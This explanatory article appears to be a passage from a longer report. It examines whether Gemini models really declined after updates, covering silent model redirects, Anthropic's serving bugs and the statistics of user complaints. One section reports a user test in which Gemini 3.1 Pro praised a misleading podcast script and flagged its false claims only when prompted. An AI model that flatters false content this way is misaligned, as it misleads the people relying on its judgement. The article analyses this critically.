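Google's smaller models addressed some of these complaints. Hydrogen, released two days after Carbon, even scored higher than Argon on the index. Neon followed on 18 November, priced at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, 凤凰网 reported. Until the end of the month, Neon, the middle model, therefore cost more per token than the discounted flagship. Flavio Copes, who teaches programming, tried Neon on two small coding tasks, a rewrite, and a search through a very long text. It got everything right, though it did a lot of thinking on the short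 tasks. Copes (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, also notes that Neon came second on SimpleBench and advises against paying for its highest setting, which is rarely worth the cost.

### The standing in early December

Carbon led the Intelligence Index for less than two weeks. Anthropic took first place with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, the day before Carbon became available to the public. Google therefore never had the top-ranked model on general sale during this period. Carbon still led some tests after that, including the one for completing assignments across business apps. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so the October comparisons with GPT-6 Astra no longer describe its best model.

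Google was again one of the three companies with the strongest public models, which it had not been in early September. In general ability, it was probably a little behind Anthropic, whose models also did better in the main coding rankings, and not clearly ahead of the third company. Its clearest advantage was that its large models rarely guessed. Its price advantage had shrunk because the introductory rates for Argon and Carbon were due to end on 30 November.

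## When users say a model has got worse

People on Google's developer forum have complained that Gemini got worse after almost every large release since spring 2025. They said the May and June updates of Gemini 2.5 Pro were worse than the March original, Gemini 3 was worse than 2.5, and 3.1 was worse than 3. These complaints are unlikely to all be true, because Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the Intelligence Index in February 2026. But some were right, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, users could show that Google had replaced the model they were requesting.

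### The March version that turned into the May version

A program that uses a model through the API specifies it by name. In spring 2025, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" meant the version of 25 March. On 6 May Google released a newer version, 05-06, and began sending requests for the March version to it. Kilpatrick (2025) mentioned the switch near the end of the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, and told developers that "no action is required to use the improved model". Anybody who missed that paragraph got different answers with no error message to explain them. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long protest thread on the forum, a paying customer described spending hours looking for a mistake in their own code. They had requested the March version, but the response data named the May one.

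Another participant in the same thread tested the March and May model names on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. They fixed the settings that control randomness, so that the same model should give nearly the same reply each time, and compared the texts, their lengths and the probabilities the model gave to the words. The two names gave completely different results, so they led to different models, and the March one was still available on Vertex. The test did not show which model was better.

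As evidence, the same person pointed to a public benchmark of how well models remember long stories. The March version had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. After the switch, the model served under the redirected March name scored almost the same as the May version, while an experimental March version that Google had not redirected kept its much higher score. This is only one benchmark, but users' moods can't explain the result. Another developer in the thread reported that their company's internal tests were now failing in many cases.

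The May version was better at coding, as Google had promised. A founding member of the coding company Cognition said it was the first model to pass one of the company's tests, a large reorganisation of existing software. It was therefore fair to call the model improved for building web apps, but not for comparing long legal texts.

Google released another version on 5 June, partly to fix problems from an earlier update, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The results were again mixed. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605*, the new version gained 24 points on LMArena, but on LiveBench, a collection of tests, it fell from fourth place to below Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models. It also did worse than the May version on a hallucination test, though still better than its main competitors. One user quoted there found it better at long texts than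 the May version. A forum user who summarised legal documents found it left out facts that decided who was liable.

On 26 June Google redirected both the March and May model names to the finished 2.5 Pro. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer noticed that the May version's answers had become less detailed and accurate and resembled the finished model's. They asked whether Google had silently redirected it, and a reply, apparently from Google's staff, confirmed that it had. This case doesn't show how often users detect a switch correctly, because those who suspect one wrongly seldom get a definite answer.

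Google has continued to redirect requests for older models to newer ones. According to its list of API changes, requests for Gemini 3 Pro went to 3.1 Pro from 9 March 2026, 18 days after the newer model came out. On 8 October Google did the same with two models that were no longer previews, sending requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and those for 3.5 Flash to 3.6. Redirecting keeps old programs running when Google retires a model, and most developers would probably prefer that to an error message. But it also makes complaints hard to check, because the old model is no longer available for comparison.

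A change can do harm even if the new model is just as capable. Techzine reported in 2025 on a developer named Darcy, whose app handled sensitive material for people seeking help at a vulnerable time. He wanted Google to restore settings that had let the app process such material with users' consent. Google said it was aware of the report.

### Complaints about Gemini 3 and 3.1

In *Gemini 3 review after 1 month*, a writer who had spent months refining instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro needed ten days to redo them for Gemini 3. Any model that responded to instructions differently, even a better one, would have required this work. The writer's other complaints are harder to explain that way. Gemini 3 sometimes lost track of what the writer had said two messages earlier, and some of its Linux advice could have damaged the computer.

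The poster who opened *Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade* asked Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 to delete one section of a file and keep another, which contained a part with a similar name. Gemini 2.5 got it right the first time, while 3.0 deleted both sections five times in a row. The poster wouldn't share the file, so nobody else could repeat the test. If the five attempts were in one conversation, they are also weaker evidence than five separate failures, because a model that can see its earlier mistake may well repeat it.

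A financial analyst's complaint in *Gemini 3.1 vs 2.5 Pro* is more useful, because anyone with the documents could count the errors it describes. The analyst told the models to pick the larger of two share counts, and Gemini 3.x picked the smaller. When asked to go through every note in annual reports, it also skipped some, whereas 2.5 Pro had gone through them all in order.

Other users thought a model had declined after its release. Two people who replied to the writer's review had found Gemini 3 excellent at launch, but one of them called it "borderline unusable" from about mid-December. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview got significantly worse*, users described the same thing happening to 3.1 Pro in spring 2026. Google's list of changes shows no new version of either model at those times. In December, some people may have been using the smaller Gemini 3 Flash without realising it, because it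 became the default in the app on the 17th. That doesn't explain the complaints about 3.1 Pro, which came from Google AI Studio, a website for developers where users choose the model themselves.

### A test with one podcast script

In February 2026, a user described what they called a controlled test in a post titled *Critical Model Judgment Degradation*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro the same Chinese podcast script, which claimed, among other things, that an AI could read minds with 100% accuracy, and asked each model for its thoughts. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out two misleading claims and warned about misinformation. Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the script as "insightful and groundbreaking" and recommended sharing it, but found six problems when the user told it to look for them.

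The user was right to give both models the same script and the same request, which most people who complain on the forum don't do. But the post describes only one script and one answer per model. If both versions praised such a script half the time, one run of each would still make 3.0 look better in a quarter of tests. The user also knew which model had written which answer, and included no accurate script, so a model that warned about everything would have done just as well. They asked Google for API credits in return for the work, which gave them a reason to make the finding sound important.

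A better version of the test would use perhaps twenty scripts, half of them accurate, with several runs each and a grader who doesn't know which model wrote what. It might well confirm the result, since sycophancy was already a common complaint about Gemini. A model that praises nonsense until someone tells it to look for faults is worse at reviewing scripts. But 3.1 found six problems when asked, which suggests that it could still spot false claims and had become less likely to point them out unprompted.

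### Behaviour and ability

Researchers had the same argument about GPT-4 in 2023. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models got worse at some tasks and better at others, and GPT-4 followed instructions less well in June. Many readers took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting stupider. But Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

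One of the most striking results, an apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability to tell whether a number is prime, came from a flaw in the test. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) describes how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found it. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so March scored far higher. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline vanished. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, each version would have scored around 50%, because both were guessing.

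In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, meaning what a model can do, from behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt. A chatbot gets its capabilities mostly from the first stage of training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat for an update. Later adjustments are much cheaper and can easily change its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the prime-number test, but a developer whose prompt worked on Monday and fails on Tuesday has a problem whether or not a different prompt would bring the ability back.

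Newer studies have also found changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also points out a weakness in this research, that none of the studies it reviews states how small a change its method could detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou came closest by asking the same version the same questions again, and found that its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. A difference of that size between two versions could therefore be random variation.

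### Hidden changes and faults

A model can also get worse in use when its developer hasn't released a new version. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which twice investigated complaints about Claude and published its findings.

A change to the hidden instructions is the simplest case. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its coding harness, to keep text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

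Spending less computing time on each answer has a similar effect. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests showed only slightly weaker results, but users said Claude felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. Gemini's users have suspected the same thing. One said that the June 2025 version of 2.5 Pro thought for half or a third as long as before, even at the highest setting, and others saw 3.1 Pro skip its thinking in spring 2026 and then make mistakes in code. Developers can check this, because Gemini's API reports how many tokens a model spent on thinking. Another popular theory, that Google had quantized the model (stored its numbers less precisely to save computing power), is hard for them to check.

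Then there are faults in serving, the work of running a model on thousands of machines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and early September 2025:

- Anthropic's system sent some requests to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted answers from three models, for between four days and just over a week. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code.
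- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, disturbed how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose its next words for almost two weeks.

Users had noticed the decline by late August, and many guessed that Anthropic was saving money or had secretly changed its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concludes that the users were right, and they were, at least about the decline. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand and said the faults were accidental, but outsiders can't verify its account. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) thanks users for detailed reports that helped the company find the faults.

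Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, suppose a fault affects 16% of requests in a given hour and makes each of those 10 percentage points more likely to fail. The average score falls by only 1.6 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. But if the fault strikes at random, someone who sends 20 requests in that hour has a 97% chance of meeting it at least once. Users can notice a rare fault before it shows up in an average score, because they remember the strange answers.

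Another fault in spring 2026 would also have escaped most outside tests. When a Claude Code session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Instead it did so at every turn from then on, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its work. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark run through it would not have detected the fault. A Gemini user complained that Google's engineers had dismissed problems because they couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic couldn't at first reproduce the real faults in its own product either. Nobody seems to have traced the complaints about Gemini 3.1 Pro to a cause, so a hidden change is possible but unproven.

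### Complaints about a model that hasn't changed

Suppose Google releases a new version that is exactly as good as the old one, and each user tries both on five prompts and picks the answer they prefer each time. Each version has an even chance of winning each comparison, so there are 32 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. In five of them the new version loses four times, and in one it loses all five, so 6/32 or about 19% of users will find the new version worse on at least four prompts. Another 19% will find it better on at least four.

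With 10,000 users, that makes nearly 1,900 people with apparently good evidence of a decline that never happened. If one in a hundred of them writes a post, the forum gets 19 complaints. People whose work is going well have less reason to post there. The table shows how the share changes if the new version really is better or worse, and if users try more prompts:

| New version gives the better answer | Users who find it worse on at least 4 of 5 prompts | Worse on at least 16 of 20 |
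|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 9% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 34% | 5% |

When users try five prompts each, a worse version disappoints only about four times as many of them as a better one. A thread full of complaints is therefore weak evidence by itself, because one would appear whether or not the model had got worse. A sudden rise in complaints is stronger evidence, especially if people who haven't read each other's posts describe the same fault. When users try 20 prompts each, the worse version disappoints about 160 times as many, so one careful tester's results can be better evidence than a long thread.

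Users' expectations also rise. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was declining and thought people were seeing more of its flaws "now that the novelty has worn off". He also criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes, which made it impossible to tell whether they had got worse. His explanation fits the people who loved Gemini 3 for its first few weeks at least as well as a secret change does. It fits the failed long-story benchmark of May 2025 much less well, because novelty doesn't affect a benchmark's results.

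Users also give a model harder work once they trust it, often without noticing. One admirer of the March version of 2.5 Pro found that it failed badly only at around 150,000 to 200,000 tokens. Somebody whose novel or program grows by a few thousand tokens a day will reach that limit after a couple of months, and the model will seem to have suddenly become forgetful.

A better rival can also make an unchanged model seem worse. In *Claude vs. Gemini and Gemini loses by a mile*, a developer described using Gemini on one project and Claude Fable 5 on another, and decided that Gemini was horrible and never got it right. Claude may well have been much better for this work, but because the projects were different, the comparison can't show how much better it was or whether Gemini had changed.

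Early mistakes may also affect later judgements. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, and so make errors, were less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The experiment tested forecasts, years before Gemini existed, so it can't show how much the telescope error or the glue pizza answer still affects opinions of Google's models. Measuring the brand's effect would require showing people identical answers, half labelled "Gemini" and half "Claude". LMArena hides the models' names, but nobody on the forum was comparing unlabelled answers.

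The financial analyst who complained about skipped notes also asked how to tell when it is safe to move to a newer model. The analyst could test both models on twenty old annual reports for which the correct share counts and number of notes are already known. Running each model several times on every report, and counting the errors before checking which model made them, would mostly answer the question for that kind of work. Google still offers the 2.5 models through the API, but since September 2026 only to developers who had actively used them before. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available there, so anyone who preferred it to 3.1 cannot run the same test.
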